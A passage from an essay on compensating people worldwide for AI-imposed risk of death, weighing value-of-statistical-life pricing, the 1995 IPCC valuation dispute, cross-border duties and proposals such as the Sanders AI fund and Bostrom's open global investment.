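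The experts also rated seven groups' vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. Users of AI, and people whom AI affects without their using it, were rated the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4, mostly because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 on most risks. The responsibility ratings were nearly the reverse. General-purpose developers scored 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most of them, while the people affected scored 2 or 3.

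The experts' scores are useful for deciding who should pay, but they don't help much with dividing the money. The subscriber is a user and the girl is an affected non-user, and the experts put both groups at the top of the scale. The developers' scores apply to companies, so we can infer little from them about an individual engineer.

The study rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy, and information, finance and national security came out highest. It didn't compare countries, rich people with poor people, or old people with young. Among the experts whose region Saeri and colleagues report, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. The top of the severity scale also doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills just over a million people from one that kills everybody, and that is the distinction that matters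 most when comparing the girl with the subscriber.

### How the mix of dangers changes the shares

A simple example shows why. Suppose everyone faces a 1% risk of extinction. There is also a 2% chance of a lesser disaster, which would kill 3% of people in rich countries and 9% of people in poor ones. Only one of the two can happen, so a person's total risk of death is the sum:

- In a rich country: 1% + (2% × 3%) = 1.06%
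- In a poor country: 1% + (2% × 9%) = 1.18%

Suppose a lesser AI disaster carries a 0.06% risk of death for someone in a rich country and a 0.18% risk for someone in a poor one. If both also face a 0.01% risk from extinction, their total risks are 0.07% and 0.19%, so the person in the poor country faces almost three times the danger. If the extinction risk is much larger, their total risks are nearly equal, even though the lesser disaster is still three times as deadly in the poor country. These numbers are invented, but a larger extinction risk always makes the ratio between the two totals closer to one.

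| Risk of extinction | Total risk, rich country | Total risk, poor country | Poor country's risk as a multiple of rich country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.06% | 10.18% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 1.06% | 1.18% | 1.11 |
| 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.24% | 2.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 2.71 |
| 0% | 0.06% | 0.18% | 3.00 |

The multiple in the last column is 3 − 2*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the rich person's total risk that comes from extinction. It is three when there is no extinction risk and falls towards one as extinction makes up more of the total.

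People who disagree about the probability of extinction should therefore also disagree about shares. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% has almost no reason to pay people in poor countries more for their exposure, while someone who dismisses the risk of extinction but worries about AI-designed viruses should pay them up to three times as much as people in rich countries. If the two people in the example split $100 in proportion to risk, the one in the poor country would get about $53 with extinction at 1% and $73 with extinction at 0.01%.

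In absolute terms, though, the person in the poor country faces the same extra risk in every row, 0.12 percentage points. If a fund could pay every claim in full at a fixed price per unit of risk, that person would get the same extra sum however likely extinction was. The multiple matters only when the fund is too small to do this and has to pay in proportion to each person's risk.

The result also depends on the assumed threefold difference in death rates, which may be too large. Evidence from Covid suggests a difference nearer twofold. If the lesser disaster killed 6% of people in poor countries instead of 9%, the multiple would be 1.06 with a 1% chance of extinction and 1.86 with a 0.01% chance.

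Age can easily matter more than country. If the girl lives in the poor country, the subscriber lives in the rich one, and the chance of extinction is 1%, the girl's expected loss is 1.18% of seventy years, or about ten months. The subscriber's is 1.06% of twelve years, or about six and a half weeks. Almost all of that difference comes from their ages. The difference would be somewhat smaller if the lesser disaster resembled Covid, because the subscriber's chance of dying would then be well above the national average and the girl's well below.

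### Counting vulnerability twice

In the example, the disaster is equally likely everywhere, but people in poor countries have a higher chance of death because they are more vulnerable. If a fund pays according to the chance of death, its payments therefore already reflect the effect of bad hospitals.

Suppose the fund overlooks this when it considers the lesser disaster alone. It starts with the correct figures of 0.06% and 0.18%, then triples the payment to people in poor countries because their hospitals are bad. The ratio of payments is now nine to one, although people in poor countries are only three times as likely to die.

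Published ratings make it easy to count the same factor twice. Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability to include both exposure and sensitivity, so anyone who multiplied their vulnerability scores by a measure of exposure would count exposure twice. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their vulnerability category may overlap with coping capacity, which covers emergency services and other means of responding to a shock. A country with weak health care could be marked down in both categories, and again for having a low income. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have kept the two categories separate, but decided that this definition would be too difficult to apply.

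Some kinds of vulnerability do need a separate entry. Suppose a cyberattack shuts the banks for a month and two people survive it, one with enough food at home and the other with nothing to eat after the first week. Their chances of death don't reflect that difference, so a fund could compensate for it without paying twice for the same harm. How much it should pay for weeks of hunger, or for a small chance of death, is a different question.

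### Why poverty is a poor guide to exposure

A fund that couldn't measure exposure might use national income instead, which is easy to look up. For Covid, this would have worked tolerably well on average but been badly wrong for particular countries.

In the estimates for 204 countries, the region that combines central Europe, eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest excess death rate of any large region, at 270 per 100,000 across 2020 and 2021. This is the girl's region, since it includes Azerbaijan, but it also includes Mongolia, which had fewer deaths than expected, as did Japan, a much richer country. In the pooled figures for 79 countries, Africa had 35 excess deaths per 100,000, less than half the rate for high-income countries, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be below zero or above 100.

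Some dangers may be greater in rich countries. A cyberattack does the most damage where people depend on computers for money, power and medical care, which is why Gandhi and colleagues count reliance on digital services as a vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The experts in the Delphi study rated finance as much more vulnerable than farming. A village without a bank wouldn't lose savings in an attack on banks, but it could go hungry if the attack held up food deliveries.

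Countries that use little AI can still be exposed, because they can come to depend on systems they cannot check. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that countries are unevenly exposed because their governments differ in their ability to audit and monitor AI, and that countries which adopt systems built elsewhere are especially vulnerable.

Income only roughly predicts how prepared a government is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on their laws, testing, incident reporting and other arrangements for handling advanced AI. High-income countries did best overall, but upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the poorer ones, and countries with similar overall scores had quite different weaknesses. Only three of the 24 were lower-middle-income or low-income, so the comparison is weak evidence about the poorest places.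 It also measures policies, so a country could score well and still have very little medical equipment, such as ventilators.

National averages also hide differences between people. A wealthy family in a poor country may have a private doctor and a generator, while a homeless person in a rich country has neither.

For a lesser disaster, a fund would do better to estimate deaths directly, for each country and kind of disaster, than to pay by poverty. The estimates would be rough and take a lot of work, but poverty can be a misleading measure of who is at risk. In 2020 and 2021, Bulgaria had 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people and Lesotho had 447, partly because Bulgaria's population is much older. A fund that paid by poverty would have sent most of the money to Lesotho, because Bulgaria is roughly ten times as rich per person.

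## Putting a figure on a claim

Suppose the girl and the subscriber each face a 1% chance of being killed by AI. To compensate them, a fund needs a price for that chance. Governments already price risks of death using the value of a statistical life when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. This value is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction.

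*The Use of Average Damages*, from a 2001 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million, although nobody in the example has named a price for their own certain death.

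Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. If a job carries an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $960 a year more than a similar safe job, its workers value a statistical life at $9.6 million. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses this figure for the United States, and American government departments use similar ones.

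### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

Jones asked how much to spend on making AI safer, so the answer also depends on how much that spending reduces the risk. In the main version of the model, half the risk can't be removed however much is spent, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output during Covid, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

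Someone who is owed compensation doesn't need to care about any of that. Even if no amount of spending could reduce the risk, the girl still faces it, and if $100,000 is the right price for it, she is owed $100,000.

In 2025 there were about 8.2 billion people. At $100,000 each, their claims come to $820 trillion, nearly seven times the world's yearly economic output. A fund might raise $75 billion by selling 5% of Anthropic, which would cover about 1/11,000 of the total.

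### When the price depends on income

The $10 million figure is American, and most countries have no reliable figure of their own. Viscusi and Masterman estimate one for each of 189 countries with this formula:

Value in a country = American value × (income per head in the country ÷ American income per head)^*e*

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the value responds to income. If *e* is 1, people with half the income would pay half as much for the same cut in risk. Viscusi and Masterman analyze 953 estimates from 68 studies and find an elasticity of about 0.5 within the United States and 1.1 elsewhere. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so they use 1.

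Viscusi and Masterman estimate the value of a statistical life at $9.631 million in the United States, $1.129 million in Azerbaijan and $45,000 in Burundi. At those values, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $96,310 for the subscriber, $11,290 for the girl and $450 for someone in Burundi. The girl would get about 12 cents for every dollar the subscriber gets.

The figures for poor countries are extrapolations, because only two of the thirteen foreign countries in the data, India and Pakistan, weren't rich. Masterman and Viscusi's *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* also finds an elasticity of about 1 for poorer countries, using surveys instead of wages. But the girl's claim depends heavily on the elasticity. It rises to about $31,700 with the American elasticity and falls to about $1,300 with an elasticity of 2. An elasticity of 2 would also make a statistical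 life in Burundi worth $208, less than a year's income there.

With an income elasticity of 1, a statistical life is worth about 172 years of average income in every country. A 1% risk to everyone is therefore worth about 1.7 years of world output, or roughly $205 trillion. This is a quarter of $820 trillion because most people are poorer than Americans.

### The 1995 dispute

In 1995 the climate panel came close to endorsing values like these. A team led by the economist David Pearce had estimated the cost of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, including the cost of the resulting deaths. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, reported that the team's unpublished documents valued a life at £940,000 in Europe and North America and £62,500 in developing countries. The team valued lives in the former Soviet Union, which would include those of the girl's grandparents,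 at £180,000. It conceded in the documents that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

The values mattered because most of the deaths would be in developing countries. The team put the total damage at 1.5% to 2% of world output, and some estimates put the cost of cutting emissions higher than that, so a reader might conclude that letting the world warm was cheaper. According to Times Higher Education, the people who wrote the chapter's summary said that equal values would have led to the opposite conclusion.

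India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reports that delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the summary in Geneva that July and asked for a single value, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". The summary the IPCC eventually published says there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives". Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* says the report came out six months late.

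In 1995, the values were only one step in an estimate of damage, and nobody was proposing to pay people based on them, but they still nearly caused the report to fail. A fund that used income-based values would pay the subscriber more than eight times as much as the girl for the same chance of death, imposed by the same companies. Companies would also pay less for endangering poor people than rich people.

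### Budgets and debts

David Pearce defended the chapter by saying that people with different incomes value risks differently, and that it merely reported this. If governments valued everyone equally, he said, "we would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving."

This is a good argument about budgets. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) explain that the value of a statistical life describes how much of their own income people would give up to reduce their own risk. Suppose Burundi's government had to spend up to $10 million to save one statistical life. About 38,000 people there earned that much in total in a year when Viscusi and Masterman made their estimates. Burundians might reasonably prefer to spend the money on food and schools.

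But other people put the girl in danger, and they would be the ones paying. She isn't deciding how to spend her own income. A driver who wrecks a poor man's cart owes him the price of a cart, not the amount the man could have afforded to pay the driver to steer around it.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, made a similar argument against the climate chapter. They wanted to measure losses by willingness to accept, meaning the least people would take as compensation, and to use one value for everybody. Two of the chapter's economists, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, replied that willingness to accept also rises with income, because $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. They preferred to correct for unfairness by giving poor regions more weight when adding up the damage.

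They are probably right that the girl would accept less than the subscriber. But she would do so because she needs the money more, and that is a poor reason to let the companies pay her less.

### Other ways to set the price

A fund could use one value for the whole world. The IPCC's 1995 summary points out that using the global average could leave the total unchanged while moving much more of it to developing countries, whereas using the rich countries' value would multiply the total several times. In the AI example, the global average is about $2.5 million, so everyone would get $25,000 for a 1% risk, and the total would stay at about $205 trillion.

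The argument for using one value for everyone is that the girl's death would be no less bad than the subscriber's. The argument against it is that an average isn't what individuals would pay, as the IPCC's 2001 report concedes. The subscriber could complain that $25,000 is about a quarter of what American regulators would value the same risk at.

Another possibility is to pay for years of life lost. Jones does something like this, reducing the $10 million for a 40-year-old with forty years left to $7.5 million for someone with thirty. If $2.5 million stands for forty years, each year is worth $62,500. A 1% risk to the girl's seventy years is then worth $43,750, and a 1% risk to the subscriber's twelve is worth $7,500. This fits the fact that she has more to lose. But if the fund used each country's own life expectancy, it would pay people less for living in places where people die young,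 so it would need a single table for everyone. (The IPCC also mentions a "human capital" method, which counts only lost earnings. It would give almost nothing to a retired subscriber.)

Finally, a fund could pay a flat sum per unit of risk, such as $2.50 for each one-in-a-million chance of death. A 1% risk is 10,000 of those units, so the payment is again $25,000. This gives the same result as a world value of $2.5 million, but governments could agree on the rate without agreeing on what a life is worth, which would have helped in Geneva. But a rate that isn't based on any measurement is easy to bargain down, and at one cent per unit the girl would get $100.

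| Method, for a 1% risk of death | The girl | The subscriber | Her part of $100 split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American value for everyone | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Value proportional to national income | $11,290 | $96,310 | $10 |
| One world value of $2.5 million | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50 |
| Years of life lost, at $62,500 a year | $43,750 | $7,500 | $85 |
| Flat $2.50 per one-in-a-million chance | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50 |

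If the fund is too small to pay everyone in full, the last column matters most. The girl does equally well under the American value and the world value, although one gives her a claim four times as large as the other.

### Why large risks are different

All of these methods multiply a price by a probability, which works only when the probability is small. Meyer and Cooper note that analysts normally value individual risks below 1%, but give up and treat the life as infinitely valuable when the risk is high enough.

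A simple model shows what goes wrong. An American has $2 million to spend over the rest of her life, and money is no use to her once she is dead. Let *u* measure how good her life is, with death counting as zero, and let *p* be her risk of death. The most she would pay to remove the risk, *P*, and the least she would accept to take it on, *A*, satisfy these equations:

- *u*($2 million − *P*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*($2 million)
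- (1 − *p*) × *u*($2 million + *A*) = *u*($2 million)

Suppose each doubling of her money improves her life by the same amount, with *u*(*w*) = 5 + ln(*w* ÷ $2 million), where *w* is her money. Her value of a statistical life is then $10 million, and the equations give the following sums.

| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most she would pay | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,975 | $10,035 |
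| 1% | $100,000 | $97,500 | $103,600 |
| 10% | $1 million | $787,000 | $1.49 million |
| 25% | $2.5 million | $1.43 million | $8.59 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.84 million | $295 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.99 million | No sum is enough |

At 1% the three columns nearly agree, so Jones's multiplication is safe. At Hubinger's 10%, she would demand almost twice as much to accept the risk as she would pay to avoid it. Willingness to pay is a bad basis for charging companies because it can never exceed what she has, so each extra point of risk adds less to the charge. A company would pay $1.43 million for the first 25 percentage points and only about $410,000 more for the next 25.

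Willingness to accept doesn't have this flaw, but it is hard to use. People can name any figure they like, and a single person who would refuse the risk at any price makes the total infinite. A fund would have to choose a finite sum.

Extinction raises another problem because wage studies cover workers who expect their families to outlive them. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), having children can partly offset the impatience that comes from knowing one will die, but a risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient. Impatient people care less about the future and so would pay less to protect it. A fund that based compensation on willingness to pay might therefore give people less because they took extinction seriously.

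### Choosing a probability

Jones uses 1% as a benchmark, but also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates ranging from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk.

At $10 million a life, a 0.1% risk comes to $10,000 per person, or $82 trillion in total. A 10% risk comes to $8,200 trillion, or 68 years of world output, and at that level of risk simple multiplication already gives too low a figure. In Jones's model, a 0.1% risk would justify spending nothing on prevention, because the money would do too little good, but each person would still be owed $10,000 in compensation.

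*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates can also differ because they cover different periods, assume different safeguards or count different outcomes. A fund would have to decide all three before it chose a number. It would also have to leave out dangers that AI developers didn't create. Growiec and Prettner cite an average forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus that puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with AI accounting for about 8 of those 9 percentage points.

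It's hard to know whom to trust to set the figure. Companies and claimants both have a stake in it, since a higher figure would mean larger payments. Even disinterested forecasters have a reason to be optimistic because, as Growiec and Prettner note, no one would be left to penalize them for being wrong if everyone died. The least bad option would probably be an independent panel that published its reasoning and revised its figure every year.

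The panel could start with the developers' own estimates. According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at about 10% to 25%. American courts generally let one side use the other side's statements as evidence, and a company whose chief executive has put the danger at 25% can hardly argue that nobody foresaw it.

Using those statements as the price would be a mistake, though. Each is about the risk from AI as a whole, so three companies whose chief executives each say 10% have not admitted to 30% between them. And if each company paid according to its chief executive's estimate, one whose chief executive said 0% would owe nothing, and the others would soon say the same. The statements are better evidence that the companies knew about the danger than of how large it is.

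A tenfold error in the probability would matter much less when dividing a fixed fund than when paying every claim in full. If everyone's risk is ten times higher than the panel thought, and the mix of dangers is the same, everyone's claim is ten times larger but their shares of the fund don't change.

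## People outside the countries that build AI

The girl lives in Azerbaijan, and most of the companies that endanger her are in the United States or China. If those countries compensated only their own citizens, she would get nothing, though she faces the same risk of extinction as the subscriber. Whether that would be fair depends on what kind of duty compensation is.

### Sharing with people and endangering them

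Many philosophers think we owe more to our fellow citizens than to foreigners. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that duties to reduce economic inequality arise only among people who live under the same state, because the state forces its laws on them and claims to act in their name. David Miller argues that members of a nation have special duties to one another. If either is right, Americans may help poor Americans before poorer people abroad.

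Neither view lets Americans endanger foreigners more freely than they endanger each other. Nagel thinks everyone has basic rights against violence, whatever state they live in, and Miller also accepts that foreigners' basic rights limit what a nation may do. Suppose a factory on a border river poisons ten people on each bank. The owner may give money to the school in his own town and none to the school across the river, but he can't compensate only the ten victims who share his nationality.

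The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 1988 that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may tax its citizens, conscript them, or divert a river that their farms depend on, but it may not do these things to people in a neighboring country. One plausible reason is that citizens share in the benefits of these policies and foreigners usually don't. By this reasoning, the girl's claim could be stronger than the subscriber's.

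Cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz and Simon Caney argue that demanding duties of economic justice extend across borders. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) summarises their reasons, which are that the world economy also depends on large-scale cooperation, enforces its rules by coercion, and shapes people's lives whether or not they agree to it. The girl's claim to compensation for danger doesn't depend on whether the cosmopolitans are right. The dispute would matter if a fund had money left over after compensating everyone, since Nagel's view might let Americans keep the surplus. But a surplus is unlikely, because a 1% risk of death for everyone gives rise to claims of about $205 trillion.

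The distinction between sharing and endangering is less clear when a company has been careful. If its risks are reasonable and it has done nothing wrong, a payment to the girl might look more like a share of the proceeds than a remedy, so Nagel's limit could apply. But on Hansson's view, others may expose her to risk only as part of a fair system that works to her advantage. If that system doesn't extend to Azerbaijan, it can't justify exposing her.

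### Reasons to pay citizens first

A government answers first to its own people, which is a good reason for it to spend its own money on them. A charge on AI companies for the risk they impose would be different, because most of the people at risk live in other countries. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If everyone has an equal claim, about 96 cents of every dollar collected belongs to people elsewhere. The American government could fairly collect the other four cents for its citizens, but if it kept the whole dollar, it would be giving them compensation owed to people in other countries.

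Americans might reply that their taxes paid for much of the research, which could entitle them to a return, as it would any investor. But when a company goes bankrupt, the people it has injured are creditors, who are paid before shareholders. By analogy, taxpayers would have a claim only on the profits left after compensation. Foreigners contributed too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention rare-earth miners and the teachers around the world who maintain the knowledge that AI companies draw on.

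Some foreign states also run AI programmes, above all China. Americans and Chinese people may therefore endanger each other, and the debts between them may partly cancel. They wouldn't cancel fully even if the risks were equal, because China has about four times as many people. Suppose American and Chinese companies each impose a 1% risk of death on everyone, and we price that risk at $25,000 per person. The American companies then owe people in China about $35 trillion, and the Chinese companies owe Americans about $8.5 trillion. Cancelling one debt against the other would also make a farmer in Sichuan pay for a programme that he doesn't run. The girl, whose country has no leading AI company, would have a claim against both sides.

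Another version of the argument is that American companies leave the girl no worse off, because Chinese companies would build the same systems if the Americans stopped. But the Chinese companies could say the same about the Americans. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but we still hold both responsible.

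The argument would be stronger if a careful American company had replaced a reckless foreign one, because the girl would then be safer. But the company would have to show that it replaced its rival and wasn't just building AI alongside it. Bostrom thinks states such as China may pursue their own projects even if they own a large part of the American ones.

### Other reasons to share the benefits

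Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments for this and mention compensation for risk only in a list of further arguments that they don't develop. The table compares their five with the argument from risk.

| Argument | Why someone abroad has a claim | When the claim runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People need technology to secure food, health, education and other essentials | When everyone's basic rights are met |
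| Global benefit | Developers can do enormous good at a relatively small cost | When sharing costs too much for the good it does |
| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that birthplace decides so much of a person's life | When people no longer have unequal prospects through luck |
| Tree of knowledge | AI depends on knowledge and work from all over the world | When contributors have had a fair return |
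| Economic institutions | The rules of the world economy are unjust, and technology can help correct the results | When those injustices have been remedied |
| Imposed risk | Developers endanger people who never agreed to it | When developers have paid for the risk |

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments do not always apply in the same cases as the argument from risk. If AI turned out to be perfectly safe and made its owners very rich, all five would still support sharing the wealth, but nobody would have a claim to compensation for danger. If AI were dangerous and never made a profit, the argument from risk would be just as strong, while the other five would be much weaker.

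The two arguments also differ in who has a claim. Under the argument from human rights, someone who can't afford medicine is owed the most, and the subscriber, whose basic needs are met, is owed nothing. Under the argument from risk, the subscriber has a claim too.

The argument about knowledge is hard to apply to an eight-year-old girl in a village, since it isn't obvious what she has contributed to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the same objection about fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands. One of their answers is that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, so everyone is due a return when companies use them. Another is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so paying everyone is the best way to make sure that contributors get something. For children, they suggest that the return might take the form of investment in the future of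 knowledge, which seems closer to funding schools than to paying cash. The argument from risk doesn't depend on these answers, because the girl is in danger whether or not she has contributed.

Someone can have several of these claims at once. If the girl is poor and in danger, she might be entitled to medicine because she is poor and to money because she is in danger. A free AI tutor might satisfy Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who are open to any method that brings people a real material benefit. It would be a less obvious way to settle a debt, since creditors don't normally have to accept whatever the debtor makes.

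### Whom current proposals would pay

In June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies and put it in a public fund. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a yearly dividend of 5% could pay over $1,000 to "everyone in America". The arithmetic is right:

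- 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year.
- Divided among about 341 million Americans, that is about $1,030 each.
- Divided among 8.3 billion people, it is about $42 each.

Americans would get less than $1,030 in cash if some of the money went to health care, education and housing, which the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* allows, according to a summary.

Sanders justified the tax to the Senate by saying, "Since AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity ..." Leddy reports this argument in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, along with the plan to send the payments to Americans. It's hard to see how the premise justifies paying only Americans unless they supplied nearly all of humanity's knowledge. The bill would also move some money from foreigners to Americans. Existing shareholders would keep half of each company, so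 a foreign pension fund would lose half its stake and its members would get no dividend.

If each person's claim for a 1% risk of death is valued at $25,000, the $7 trillion fund would cover about 3% of the world's claims. If it were reserved for Americans, it would cover 82% of their claims. A compromise might give Americans half of the yearly $350 billion as a return on American research and divide the other half among everyone in the world. Each American would then get about $530 a year and each foreigner about $21.

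Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. President Trump's idea is much smaller. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports talk of public stakes of 1% to 5%. If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, 5% is worth $700 billion. A fund of that size that paid out at Sanders's rate would give each American about $100 a year, or each person in the world about $4.

According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The administration had not yet decided. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that AI companies might not pay ordinary dividends for a very long time. A fund that had promised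 yearly payments might therefore have to sell shares to make them.

A national dividend could even make foreigners less safe. Trump hopes that Americans who share in the profits will like AI more. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation. If American voters came to rely on the dividend, they would have a reason to oppose safety rules that reduced it. The girl would face at least as much danger as those voters, without compensation.

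Britain has fewer large AI companies to tax, but it has things that AI companies need. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private wealth. Byrne, a Member of Parliament, gives the example of electricity. The energy regulator said in July that another 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect to the grid. Azerbaijan could copy this only if companies wanted to build there. A country's bargaining power would depend on what it had to sell, so a country without anything AI companies needed would get no share, however much danger its people were in.

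The Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share the wealth from AI, has looked at paying people everywhere. Its founding researcher Anna Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, proposes a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities and expand as money became available. This could do a lot of good even with modest sums. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a World Bank figure that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. Divided among only those people, Sanders's $350 billion would come to about $420 a year each, or $1.15 a day. (The $3 is adjusted for local prices, so $1.15 in cash would usually go further than it sounds.)

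But Yelizarova bases the dividend on humanity's shared knowledge and shared exposure to economic upheaval, not on catastrophic risk. The girl would probably have to wait, since few people in Azerbaijan live on as little as $2 a day, but people that poor are in no more danger of extinction than she is. Her payments might also be insecure. Yelizarova points out that Alaska can cut its residents' oil dividend in a budget crisis, whereas tribal law protects the casino dividends of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Alaskans can vote against a governor who cuts their dividend, but the girl might have no vote in a country that cuts hers.

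Bostrom proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) sell shares to people and governments around the world, an arrangement he calls open global investment. Any one country's share might be limited to, say, 20%. Host governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them, which would rule out the Sanders bill.

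Bostrom compares open investment with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans owned the whole project in equal shares, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. The coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. An equal dividend for everyone on Earth would score 0, but Bostrom doubts that the powerful would agree to anything so inclusive.

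This is a reasonable alternative to nationalisation, but it isn't compensation. Someone who pays $100 for a share worth $100 is no richer. The factory's owner wouldn't settle his debt to the neighbours by offering to sell them stock. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. In 2020 he and his colleagues argued that fairness required giving the girl a share of the benefits, but under this model she gets one only if somebody else pays for it.

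| Proposal | Who would get the money | What the girl would get |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | People in the United States | Nothing |
| Trump's public stake | Americans | Nothing |
| Byrne's fund | Britain | Nothing |
| Windfall Trust's global dividend | People everywhere, poorest first | A dividend, probably after a wait |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | The return on any shares bought for her |

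### What the law offers foreigners

International law already forbids states to let people use their territory to do serious damage to other states. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, that had damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. The International Court of Justice has since confirmed a general duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other countries. This is a duty to take proper care, so a government that regulated its AI companies diligently would have met it even if one of them caused a disaster.

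In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN set up, adopted articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. They cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm, which suits AI. But they apply only to harm through physical consequences. They would probably cover harm from an AI-designed virus, but they would not cover the loss of a call-centre job.

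In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the loss when prevention fails. Each state should make sure that foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory get prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or another financial guarantee. If that isn't enough, the state should help find more money. Foreign victims should also have remedies at least as good as those for domestic victims.

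These principles aren't binding. If they were, they would greatly help someone in Baku whom an American AI system had injured. Even then, they would do nothing for the girl while she is unhurt, because they deal with damage that has already happened. It could also be hard to say which state was responsible. Suppose a company trains a model in California and runs it on a server in Ireland, and a man in a third country uses it to make a virus that kills people in Azerbaijan. All three governments could blame one another.

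Azerbaijan might struggle to get the dispute before a judge. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction. The injured person could sue the company directly, but an Azerbaijani judgment is hard to collect if the company has no assets in Azerbaijan.

American courts can refuse to hear a case they think belongs elsewhere. After gas from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, victims sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. A federal judge sent the litigation to India in 1986, and the company settled three years later for $470 million. Victims of AI might do better, because an AI company may have made all its important decisions in California, whereas the Bhopal plant was in India. American negligence law doesn't pay for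 exposure alone, so the girl would face the same problem there as the subscriber.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is unjust partly because multinational companies have limited liability for what they do abroad. If they're right, the difficulty of suing these companies shows that the law is inadequate, not that foreigners have no moral claim to compensation.

Foreign governments may have more power as regulators than as litigants. Bostrom notes that they can keep a company out of their markets until it obeys their laws. Few companies would care much about losing access to Azerbaijan's market, but the European Union or India could make payment into a global compensation fund a condition of doing business there. They would be tempted, though, to collect the money for their own people instead.

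## People not yet born

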